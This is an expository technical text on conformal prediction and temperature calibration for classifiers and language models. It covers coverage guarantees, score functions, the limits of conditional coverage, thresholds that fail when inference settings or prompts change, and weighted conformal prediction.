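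The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 20 cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects what can come next. Vellore and Jha (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* that selecting the calibration cases by how well the model did on them destroys this property. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and someone calibrates only on cases it got right. The sets then contain the true class in 90% of the new cases that the model gets right. If the threshold is too low to admit the true class in any case the model gets wrong, overall coverage is 72%.

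The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that one could have drawn. A particular set of 19 may happen to contain easy cases, which makes q too low for every later input. If the cases are independent draws, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. This is because each calibration score can be replaced by the share of all cases with a lower score. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the kth smallest of the n shares.

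With 19 calibration cases, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.065. About 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 8% give coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider good enough for most purposes. At that size, raising the target to about 91.2% lets nine in ten calibration sets reach 90% coverage.

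Exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee this stronger result, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. For an extreme example, suppose someone shuffles 20 fixed cases, calibrates on 19 of them and predicts the last. Before the shuffle, the prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the true value. But the 19 cases determine which one is left, so given the calibration set, coverage is either 0% or 100%.

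A finite test set adds noise to the observed coverage, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the distribution that accounts for both the calibration set and the test set. With 1,000 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so an observed 85% is not enough to suggest a mistake in the code.

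### Three scores for classifiers

Most work on classifiers uses one of three scores. LAC, short for least ambiguous set-valued classifier, is the simple score from the introduction, one minus the probability of the candidate class. APS, or adaptive prediction sets, sorts the classes from most to least likely and adds up the probabilities down to the candidate:

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍L₎,

where L is the candidate's place in the order. RAPS, the regularised version, adds λ · max(0, L − k_reg), a penalty on every place beyond k_reg. It keeps classes far down the list from entering the set. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 1, the scores are as follows.

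| Class | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

LAC gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct. APS aims for even coverage. If the probabilities were correct, one could add labels from most to least probable until their total reached 90%, and the resulting set would contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on every kind of input.

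Suppose 80% of inputs are easy, with true class probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the rest are hard, with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model outputs exactly these probabilities, and the calibration set is very large. The LAC threshold is then 0.4, and every set contains only the top class. Overall coverage is 90.4%, with 98% on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones. The APS threshold is 0.98, so hard inputs get two classes and 90% coverage, and the average set size rises from 1 to 1.2.

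Overall coverage under APS is 96.4% in this example, more than the user asked for, because many scores are tied. A randomised version multiplies the last term of the sum, p₍L₎, by a random number between 0 and 1. This breaks the ties and brings coverage down to 90%.

### What a bad model costs

The coverage proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate. For example, suppose a three-class model always outputs the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 in some order, and always assigns 0.02 to the true class. Every calibration score under LAC is then 0.98, so the threshold is 0.98 and each set contains all three classes. The sets have perfect coverage but give no information about which class is correct.

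Real models show a milder form of this. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) applied LAC with a 90% target to six image classifiers, and coverage was within 0.1 points of the target for all six. On ImageNet, a ResNet152 with 78.3% accuracy averaged 1.95 classes per set, and a DenseNet121 with 74.4% accuracy averaged 2.73. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a ResNet34 with 95.3% accuracy averaged only 0.91. Its top guess alone would exceed the 90% target, so LAC lowers coverage by returning empty sets for some of the inputs on which the model is least confident.

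The coverage guarantee requires the model and the score to be fixed before the calibration data is used. If the network trained on the calibration cases and memorised them, it may give each true class a probability of 0.99. The LAC threshold is then 0.01, so prediction sets for new cases contain only classes with a probability of at least 0.99, which many true classes won't reach.

Choosing a temperature, or the λ in RAPS, on the same cases that set the threshold is a milder form of the same mistake. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) measures the resulting coverage gap for temperature and vector scaling as the size of the calibration set changes and, for vector scaling, the number of free parameters. A rough calculation suggests that tuning a single temperature lowers coverage only slightly. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage at any one temperature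 has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If coverage varied independently across ten temperatures and the user always picked the one with the lowest coverage, the average loss would be about 1.5 points. In practice, neighbouring temperatures give nearly the same sets, so the loss should be smaller. Tuning a separate factor for each of 1,000 classes can fit far more noise. Using separate held-out cases for tuning and for setting the threshold removes the problem.

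### What the average hides

The guarantee so far, known as marginal coverage, is only an average over all inputs and classes. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. But each patient would like to know how reliable the prediction is for someone like them.

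Class-conditional coverage requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y.

The remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each class, using only calibration cases of that class. A candidate class enters the set if its score is at most its own threshold, and the rank argument then applies within each class. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases per class, or 9,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and any class with fewer than nine is included in every set. The same method works for groups of inputs defined in advance, such as age bands.

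With a single threshold, coverage can differ widely between classes. For the ResNet152 on ImageNet, Dabah and Tirer took the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from the 90% target. The coverage of these classes missed the target by an average of 23.1 points under LAC and 16.0 under APS. Since coverage can't exceed the target by more than 10 points, gaps this large must come mainly from classes with too little coverage. Part of each gap is noise, because only about 40 test images per class were left after calibration. With so few images, even a method whose true coverage was exactly 90% in every class would show a gap of about 11 points on this measure.

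Input-conditional coverage is the strongest of these guarantees:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x.

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that for numerical outcomes, a method can guarantee coverage at each individual input under every continuous distribution only by returning sets of infinite length, which are useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that also applies when the outcome is a class.

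Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input for every distribution. For any input x and class y, however absurd the combination, we can alter the data source so that it produces this pair with a tiny probability ε and otherwise behaves as before. If inputs never repeat in the original source, x always has class y in the altered one, so the method must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. But with 1,000 calibration cases and an ε of one in a billion, the chance that the pair appears in the calibration data is about one in a million. The calibration data is almost always the same as it would have been from the original source, so the method must include y about as often with that source too.

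This holds for every x and every y, so with K classes the average set must contain at least 0.9K of them, which is 900 for ImageNet. A method that ignores the input and returns all the classes 90% of the time and none the other 10% does equally well. The result applies to well-behaved distributions as much as to strange ones, because the method can't distinguish between them. Digital images are strictly speaking discrete, but the same image recurs so rarely that the argument hardly changes.

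Limiting the guarantee to groups of a reasonable size helps less than one might hope. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A trivial way to get it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. If the sets miss the truth in only 0.5% of all cases, they can't miss it in more than 5% of the cases in such a group, even if all the misses fall there. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical outcomes, no method can give essentially shorter intervals on average than this trivial one.

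Conformal prediction can still guarantee coverage for a limited collection of groups. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into cells and guarantee coverage within each cell. Barber and colleagues allow overlapping groups and give each input the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. How rich the collection can be depends on the number of labelled cases, n. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. If the groups can separate almost every set of 2n + 2 points in this way, the trivial method is again about the best available. For groups made of all inputs within some distance of a central one, the VC dimension is the number of input variables plus one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 variables, so with fewer than about 75,000 cases, a guarantee for all such neighbourhoods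 in pixel space would require a method little better than the trivial one. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews later attempts and still describes the impossibility as a fundamental limit.

The theorem concerns guarantees made without any assumptions. A model with good probabilities may come close to even coverage under APS, as in the example with easy and hard inputs, but the user can't count on it. The user can check coverage without predefined groups by sorting labelled test cases by the size of their sets and computing the coverage for each size. If sets with one class contain the true class much less often than larger sets do, a small set is a misleading sign of certainty.

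### Better probabilities, larger sets

APS would work perfectly with correct probabilities, which is a reason to recalibrate the model before computing the scores. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* that researchers often did this without testing whether it helped. Xi and colleagues applied six calibration methods to a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, repeating each experiment 20 times with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 90% throughout. The last two columns of the table give the average number of classes per set.

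| Correction | ECE | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.79% | 4.91 | 2.56 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.62% | 6.69 | 3.58 |
| Platt scaling | 3.81% | 7.75 | 3.72 |
| Vector scaling | 4.06% | 7.35 | 3.85 |
| Bayesian method | 4.30% | 7.55 | 6.46 |
| Label smoothing in training | 4.39% | 11.9 | 9.50 |
| Mixup in training | 2.96% | 12.5 | 10.2 |

Every correction lowered the calibration error and enlarged the sets. Calibration error can't be the only cause of the larger sets, since temperature scaling and Mixup reached similar ECEs with very different set sizes. Temperature is easier to study than the two training methods because it can vary while the network stays the same, whereas each training method produces a different network. On ImageNet, Xi and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. For a VGG16 network, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from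 20 classes to 5.

Dabah and Tirer also measured class-conditional coverage. They used 10% of each validation set to fit the temperature and another 10% to compute the threshold, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The class gap in the table is the average distance from 90% coverage among the worst 5% of classes. Arrows show the change when they applied the fitted temperature.

| Model and data | Temperature | LAC set size | APS set size | APS class gap, points |
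|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

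Under APS, the larger sets made coverage more even across classes. RAPS behaved similarly, while LAC hardly changed. For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the inputs got larger sets, half got sets of the same size, and the few sets that shrank did so only slightly. When Dabah and Tirer varied the temperature from 0.3 to 2, the trade-off between set size and class coverage continued in both directions. On ImageNet, the gain in evenness is probably larger than it looks, because the gap fell from 16.0 to 13.8 and noise alone accounts for about 11 of it.

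### Why the temperature matters

Raising the temperature moves probability from the most likely classes to less likely ones, so it lowers every running total of the sorted probabilities except the last, which is always 1. Both papers prove this. The APS scores of the calibration cases therefore fall, which lowers the threshold. The scores of a new input's candidate classes also fall, and its prediction set grows if they fall faster than the threshold.

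Dabah and Tirer argue that they do for typical inputs, because hard calibration cases set the threshold. Suppose there are ten classes. In the case that sets the threshold, four classes have a logit of 3, the other six have a logit of 0, and the true class ranks fourth. A new, easier input has a logit of 4.7 for one class and 0 for the other nine.

| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the hard case | 0.931 | 0.831 |
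| New input, score of the top class | 0.924 | 0.718 |
| Score of the 2nd class | 0.933 | 0.750 |
| Score of the 4th class | 0.950 | 0.812 |
| Score of the 5th class | 0.958 | 0.844 |
| Classes in the set | 1 | 4 |

When the temperature rises from T = 1 to T = 1.5, the threshold falls by 0.10 and the top score by 0.21, so three more classes enter the prediction set. LAC would return only the top class at both temperatures. Its minimum probability for including a class is 0.23 at T = 1, where the other nine classes have only 0.01 each, and 0.21 at T = 1.5, where they have 0.03 each.

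The larger set may be appropriate. If 0.718 is the correct probability for the top class, a set with only that class would miss the true class in about 28% of such cases, so 90% coverage conditional on the input requires more classes. The overconfident model produced a one-class set because it assigned the top class too high a probability. Xi and colleagues describe the larger sets as a loss of efficiency, which is fair if the aim is small sets with 90% marginal coverage, but LAC already achieves that aim better.

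The formal results are weaker than the experiments. Xi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average set size that falls as the temperature falls, but a smaller bound doesn't prove that the sets shrink. Dabah and Tirer assume that the same hard case determines the threshold before and after scaling. They show that, above a certain temperature, making the hard case's probabilities slightly more decisive increases the fall in the running total. This explains a tendency for small changes around the hard case, but no theorem could cover all inputs, since some sets do get smaller.

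Coverage, by contrast, holds at any temperature, provided that the user fixes the temperature beforehand and applies it to both the calibration cases and the new ones. The rank argument works for any such score, including the one with T = 1.5. Mixing temperatures breaks the guarantee. In the example, computing the threshold of 0.831 at T = 1.5 and then serving the model at T = 1 would return an empty set for the easy input, because even its top class scores 0.924. Computing the threshold at T = 1 and serving at T = 1.5 would return seven classes.

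Very low temperatures fail because of rounding error. At T = 0.15, a class whose logit is 3 below the top one gets a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In single precision, which neural networks commonly use, adding a number that small to a total near 1 does not change the total. Many classes then have a score of exactly 1, and if the threshold is also 1, all of them enter the set. Xi and colleagues saw this with a ResNet18 on ImageNet at temperatures from 0.12 to 0.2, where the sets grew again and coverage rose above the target.

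### Later tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms the pattern. *LATA* (2026) tested medical models that combine images and text, at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4 and a 90% coverage target. APS and RAPS sets grew with the temperature, while LAC sets varied little and were smallest at an intermediate temperature. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) also found smaller adaptive sets at lower temperatures. Ordinary temperature scaling never reduces accuracy, but lowering the temperature did so here because the paper's method of adapting the model also depends on it.

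*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that, over 50 trials, the fitted temperature softened the probabilities of a ResNet but sharpened those of a MobileNet and a DenseNet. Only the ResNet's APS and RAPS sets became larger. So recalibration enlarges adaptive sets when it corrects overconfidence, and it should shrink them when it corrects underconfidence. Calibration itself seemed to cause the larger sets in the two 2024 papers because most of the networks in them were overconfident.

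Users may also care about more than the average set size. *Conformal Predictions for Human Action Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2025) chose the temperature that made the largest sets as small as possible, measured by the 90th to 97.5th percentiles of set size, but this made the average set larger. Someone who has to check every listed class by hand may accept a larger average to avoid a few very long lists.

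*Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) seems to disagree, reporting that APS became more efficient as T rose on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. This would happen if T multiplied the logits instead of dividing them, so the disagreement may be one of notation, and it is weak evidence against the other results.

Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, one fitted to give calibrated probabilities and another chosen for the size and evenness of the prediction sets. The data used to fit the first can also be used to estimate the effect of each candidate for the second, which leaves the threshold data untouched. A user may then see a 90% set containing a single class with a stated probability of 0.72. Both numbers can be correct, because the 0.72 applies to inputs with that output, while the 90% is an average over all inputs.

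## When the model or its data change after calibration

A conformal threshold or a fitted temperature depends on the whole pipeline that produced the calibration scores, including the source of the inputs, the model's weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and, for a language model, the prompt. Changing any of these can change the scores, even if the questions and their correct answers stay the same.

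For example, a conformal rule calibrated at temperature 1 might keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. With the earlier logits (2, 1, 0), the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the rule keeps the first two answers. If the operator then lowers the temperature to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the rule keeps only the first. If the second answer is correct, the set now misses it, even though the model ranks the answers as before.

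Recalibrating at the new temperature would also have lowered the cut-off. Suppose the calibration case that set the original cut-off had two plausible answers, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the second was correct. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06. If the same case still sets the cut-off, the rule keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.06, including the second answer in the earlier example, at 0.12.

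Temperature scaling has the same weakness. Suppose a user fits a temperature of 2 to the probabilities that an online service reports, and the service later applies a temperature of 0.5 to its logits. The two temperatures cancel out, because 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the user gets the original overconfident probabilities again.

### One model at twelve settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how much this matters for eight language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks in which the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. They ran each model at 12 settings, combining four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) with three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits). Operators often reduce precision to save memory, which is called quantization. Doula and Mühlhäuser computed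 LAC thresholds with a 90% target at each setting and tested them at the others.

Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. With 4-bit models running at temperature 0.5, coverage averaged 0.902 when the threshold came from the same setting and 0.639 when it came from one of the other 11 settings. With the worst of those 11 for each model, it averaged 0.508. The lowest coverage for any model was 0.443, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

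The table averages results across the eight 4-bit models on MMLU-Pro. Its last two columns also average over the four temperatures at which the models ran.

| Source of the threshold | Coverage at T = 0.5 | Set size at T = 0.5 | Coverage, all four temperatures | Set size, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting | 90% | 7.1 | 90% | 7.1 |
| Other settings, average | 64% | 4.0 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Other settings, worst | 51% | 2.6 | 72% | 4.9 |
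| All 12 settings pooled | 69% | 4.4 | 90% | 7.5 |
| Highest of the 12 thresholds | 92% | 7.5 | 98% | 8.9 |

Without labels, the operator could easily mistake this failure for an improvement, since the sets shrink from about seven options to four.

A lower temperature can also raise coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser don't try to predict the direction of the change, but the model's accuracy probably explains much of it. If a model is often wrong, reaching 90% coverage means keeping some answers with low probabilities, such as 0.20. Lowering the temperature reduces those probabilities further, so correct answers drop out of the sets. If the model's top guess is right more than 90% of the time, the threshold can exclude some top guesses, such as those below 0.70. Lowering the temperature raises their probability, so more of them enter the sets. With two possible answers, a top guess needs a probability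 of only about 0.60 at temperature 1 to reach 0.70 at temperature 0.5.

Qwen2.5 7B fits this explanation. It is very accurate on DBpedia-14, a test of sorting texts into 14 categories. At temperature 0.5, its coverage there was 0.908 with the matching threshold and averaged 0.946 with the others. On MobileActions, a test of choosing functions on a phone, the figures were 0.902 and 0.939, and the worst of the other thresholds gave 0.911.

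Higher temperatures had the opposite effect on the same model. Its worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 averaged only 0.220 over the four temperatures. It was 0.881 at temperature 0.5, so it must have been practically zero at the other three. An operator would at least notice this failure, since nearly all the sets there were empty. Presumably, a threshold from a low temperature required probabilities that the flatter outputs never reached.

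Temperature seems to matter more than precision, though the averages don't fully separate the two. When the models ran at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, average coverage on MMLU-Pro with thresholds from other settings was 0.639. It was 0.648 when averaged over all three precisions at that temperature, and 0.842 when averaged over all four temperatures at 4 bits. But of the 11 other settings each setting is compared with, nine differ from it in temperature and only two differ in precision alone. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either change is enough to cause a mismatch, but their averages can't show this for precision. That would require comparing pairs of settings at the same temperature.

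RAPS lost less coverage than LAC. On MMLU-Pro with 4-bit models at temperature 0.5, its coverage averaged 0.876 when the thresholds came from other settings. This may be because its penalty depends on a class's rank, which temperature doesn't change when each answer is a single token. But its prediction sets were large, averaging 8.5 options even with the matching threshold.

### Choosing a threshold for a setting nobody knows

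If the operator knows the new setting, they can run the same calibration questions through the new pipeline and compute a new threshold. This requires no new labels, because the correct answers to the questions haven't changed. The first row of the table reports this case.

A user who doesn't know the setting could pool the scores from all 12 settings and compute one threshold. Average coverage reaches the target if the settings in use occur in the same proportions as in the pool, but coverage at a single setting can be much lower. In the table, pooling gave 90% coverage over the four temperatures but only 69% at the lowest.

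Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested the maximum-threshold method, which computes a threshold for each setting and always uses the highest. Every set then contains the set that the setting's own threshold would have produced, so coverage is at least 90% at each of the 12 settings. On MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.5, this enlarges the sets only slightly, because the highest threshold is usually close to the one for that temperature. Judging from the table, however, the sets averaged about 9.4 options at the other three temperatures. The questions have only about 9.5 options on average, so the guarantee holds there because the method returns nearly every option.

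They tried to avoid this by guessing the setting from the model's outputs and using the highest threshold among the plausible settings. The sets at temperature 0.5 grew to an average of 8.6 options. The method has to split its permitted 10% error between wrong guesses about the setting and wrong answers, so it must set each threshold for 95% coverage.

### After an update to the model

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the old threshold can fail even if accuracy stays the same. For example, an update that doubled every logit would leave all the predictions the same but change the probabilities exactly as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 does. *Continual Calibration* (2026) studies language models fine-tuned on a series of tasks, and points out that a threshold from an earlier version has no guarantee for the next. Its strongest guarantees require a separate threshold and a store of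 labelled cases for each task. The fine-tuning must not use those cases, since a threshold computed from memorised cases is too strict.

Recalibration takes more work when the labels are judgments of a model's own answers. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks a system each question several times, groups identical answers and ranks them by frequency. A person then checks whether the most common answer is right on 50 to 100 questions. The system's reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions checked, so 95 correct out of 100 gives 95/101, or 94.1%. An update can change which answer is most common, so the old reliability level may no longer hold. The old judgments may not help either, because if a question has several good answers, knowing that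 "42" was right doesn't show whether a new answer of "44" is acceptable. Checking fifty answers is quick, but someone has to know that the update happened, and a company that hosts a model may not announce every change.

### When the prompt contains other people's answers

Changing a language model's prompt can change the scores as much as changing its settings. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions from a school science exam and TruthfulQA, with each model answering alone. They then repeated the questions after a fabricated conversation in which several other participants agreed on an answer.

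With a 90% target, coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the others all gave the same wrong answer, and rose to between 93% and 95% when they disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer. With a 95% target, unanimous wrong answers lowered coverage to about 86%. In one run, they removed the correct answer from the set in 19.8% of cases and restored it in 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points.

These results use one threshold for all four models, which makes some models look safer than they are. Llama 3.1 8B kept 99% coverage under pressure, mostly because the other models gave many correct answers probabilities near zero, which made the shared threshold very loose. With separate thresholds, coverage was about 72% for Llama, 61% for Qwen2.5 7B, 74% for Mistral 7B and 90% for Gemma 2 9B. The average was still 74%, so separate thresholds only changed which models lost coverage.

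Coverage fell most on questions where the model had been unsure. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at the tenth of questions on which the correct answer had only just made it into the prediction set. Coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. Someone monitoring only overall coverage would see a problem, but not how bad it was for these questions.

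This matters if software acts on its own when the set contains one answer and asks a person otherwise. When pressure changed the averaged model's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer in 12% of cases. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, though that comes from a single run.

Calibrating on prompts with the same kind of pressure restored 90% coverage by enlarging the sets from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The software then acted on its own in 3.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% without pressure. This repair also requires the operator to know in advance which prompts will contain misleading answers, and an operator who knew that could more easily remove those answers than recalibrate.

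### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

Changed inputs are a different problem, because rerunning the old questions doesn't show what the new ones look like. One solution is weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. It gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new data.

Let f(x) be the density of inputs in the calibration data and g(x) the density in the new data. The method assumes that the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), is the same in both. Define

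w(x) = g(x)/f(x),

so an input that is twice as common in the new data has a weight of 2.

Mix the n calibration cases with one new case and ask which of the n + 1 is the new one. The density of the arrangement in which it is case i is the product of f(x_j)P(y_j | x_j) over all the other cases, multiplied by g(x_i)P(y_i | x_i). Since g(x_i) = w(x_i)f(x_i), this equals w(x_i) times a product over all n + 1 cases, and that product is the same whichever case is new. The probability that case i is the new one is therefore

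w(x_i) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_{n+1})).

If the inputs haven't changed, every weight is 1 and every probability is 1/(n + 1), as in the proof for ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, the threshold for a new input x is the smallest q for which

Σ w(x_i) over calibration cases with s_i ≤ q

is at least (1 − α)(W + w(x)), where W is the total weight of the calibration cases. The new case adds its weight to the required total but not to the sum, because its true score is unknown. If no q is high enough, the method returns every class.

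For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration images were taken by day and 200 by night, and the new images are half day and half night. The weighted method gives each day image in the calibration set a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the ordinary threshold covers 95% of day images and 70% of night images, coverage was 90% on the old mixture but is 82.5% on the new one. The weighted method raises the threshold until it covers, say, 98% of day images and 82% of night images. Average coverage is then 90% again, but coverage of night images is still below 90%.

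Unequal weights also make the threshold noisier. A common measure of the effective number of cases is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which here gives 640 instead of 1,000. If all the new images were taken at night, only the 200 night images in the calibration data would count. If the new images were taken in fog, which never occurred in the calibration data, f(x) would be zero and the weight infinite, so the method would have to return every class.

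The method needs no labels from the new data, but it does need the ratio w(x), up to a constant factor, for the new input and every calibration case. People rarely know this ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives input x a probability r of being new, the estimate of w(x) is proportional to r/(1 − r). The classifier's probabilities must also be well calibrated, and errors in them can reduce coverage.

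*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that importance weighting requires an unchanged labelling rule, P(y | x), and old data that cover the whole range of the new data. Unlabelled inputs can't confirm that the labelling rule is unchanged. If a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, a patient with given symptoms is now more likely to have it, so P(y | x) has changed. That case needs weighting by class instead. The paper also warns against concluding that the labelling rule has changed just because one weighting procedure failed. A bad estimate of the weights w(x) could cause the same failure.

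Weighting does not correct for the changes in settings and prompts described earlier. Hu and Su note that their questions were the same with and without pressure, so every weight was 1 and the weighted threshold equalled the unweighted one. If the conversation counted as part of the input, w(x) would compare pressured prompts with ordinary ones, but an adversary who writes the conversation can change it at any time, so there is no fixed distribution to compare with.

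### Does a fitted temperature survive new inputs?

A 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues made this concern prominent. According to Dogah's summary, calibration got worse when the data changed, even where accuracy partly held up. More recent work mostly agrees, and finds that a temperature fitted on the original data helps less the more the data change.

A fitted temperature depends on how large the logits are and how often the model is right on the calibration data. New inputs can change both. The table shows two invented two-class models. The first is overconfident on the original data and has a fitted temperature of 2, while the second is underconfident and has a fitted temperature of 0.5.

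| Model and data | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | Confidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, original data | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Overconfident, new data | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Underconfident, original data | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Underconfident, new data | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

On the new data, the first model's temperature still improves calibration, but not nearly enough. The second model's temperature makes calibration worse, because it raises confidence when accuracy has fallen.

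*Beyond Overconfidence* found that post-hoc methods clearly improved the calibration of recent image models on ordinary images and on the two mildest levels of corruption it tested. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models find especially hard, the corrected models had a higher ECE than the uncorrected ones. The more flexible methods, isotonic regression and spline calibration, lost much of their advantage over a single temperature as the change in the data grew.

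Whether the temperature helps also depends on the measure. In the satellite images with synthetic cloud, Lehmann and colleagues found that the temperature made ECE worse from the fourth of five cloud levels, but improved the log loss even at the fifth. The Brier score showed the same pattern as ECE. The log loss penalises the most confident mistakes very heavily. A temperature above 1 makes those mistakes less confident, so it can improve the log loss while the typical prediction gets worse.

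*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes setting the temperature by a prediction's confidence rank instead of its confidence. It argues that changed inputs often make all the logits larger or smaller but mostly keep predictions in the same order. The paper reports lower calibration error even under severe changes. However, rank alone can't show that accuracy has fallen. If the most confident tenth of predictions used to be right 99% of the time and is now right 60% of the time, those predictions have the same ranks but need a much higher temperature.

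Including unfamiliar data when fitting the method may help more. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared methods on eight tasks with naturally occurring changes in the data. The most robust post-hoc methods were those whose fitting data included a small number of images unrelated to the task. Recent methods designed for changed data didn't necessarily do much better than simpler ones. Better calibration on changed data often meant worse calibration on the original kind, so the choice of method depends on how often the model will be used on each.

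## Fitting a distribution around a regression model

A regression model trained on squared error outputs one number per input, such as a delivery time of 20 minutes. It outputs no probabilities for a calibration map to correct, so anyone who wants a range has to build it from the model's past errors. The simplest methods give every prediction a range of the same width, which suits individual predictions only if the errors are about equally large for all inputs.

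### What squared error determines

Suppose each outcome equals the model's output f(x) plus Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every input. The negative log-likelihood of n training cases is then

n log σ + (1/(2σ²)) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + constant.

For any σ, the f that minimises this expression also minimises the sum of squared errors, so training on squared error is maximum likelihood under this assumption. Minimising over σ as well gives a σ² equal to the mean squared error, so fitting a Gaussian to the errors afterwards completes the same maximum-likelihood fit.

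Squared error is still a sensible loss when the noise isn't Gaussian. If the model outputs a for input x, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − a)².

For a given input, the expected squared error of a prediction a is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between a and the conditional mean, which is the average outcome for that input. The error is therefore lowest when a equals the conditional mean, for any noise with finite variance. The variance is the same for every a, so training on squared error doesn't push the model to estimate how much outcomes vary. Log loss, by contrast, pushes a classifier towards the whole set of true probabilities.

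Training therefore doesn't guarantee that a distribution added later is accurate. An estimate of 20 minutes is the correct mean if all deliveries take between 18 and 22 minutes and average 20, but also if 90% take 15 minutes and 10% take 65. In the second case, a Gaussian fitted to the errors has a standard deviation of 15 minutes and a 90% interval from about −5 to 45 minutes. The interval contains 90% of the deliveries only by luck, and the density peaks at 20 minutes, which no delivery takes.

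### One width for every input

Fitting a Gaussian to the residuals (the gaps between outcomes and predictions) requires only a calibration set. It gives every input a Gaussian centred on the prediction f(x), with the same standard deviation. This is correct if the errors at every input are Gaussian with mean zero and the same spread.

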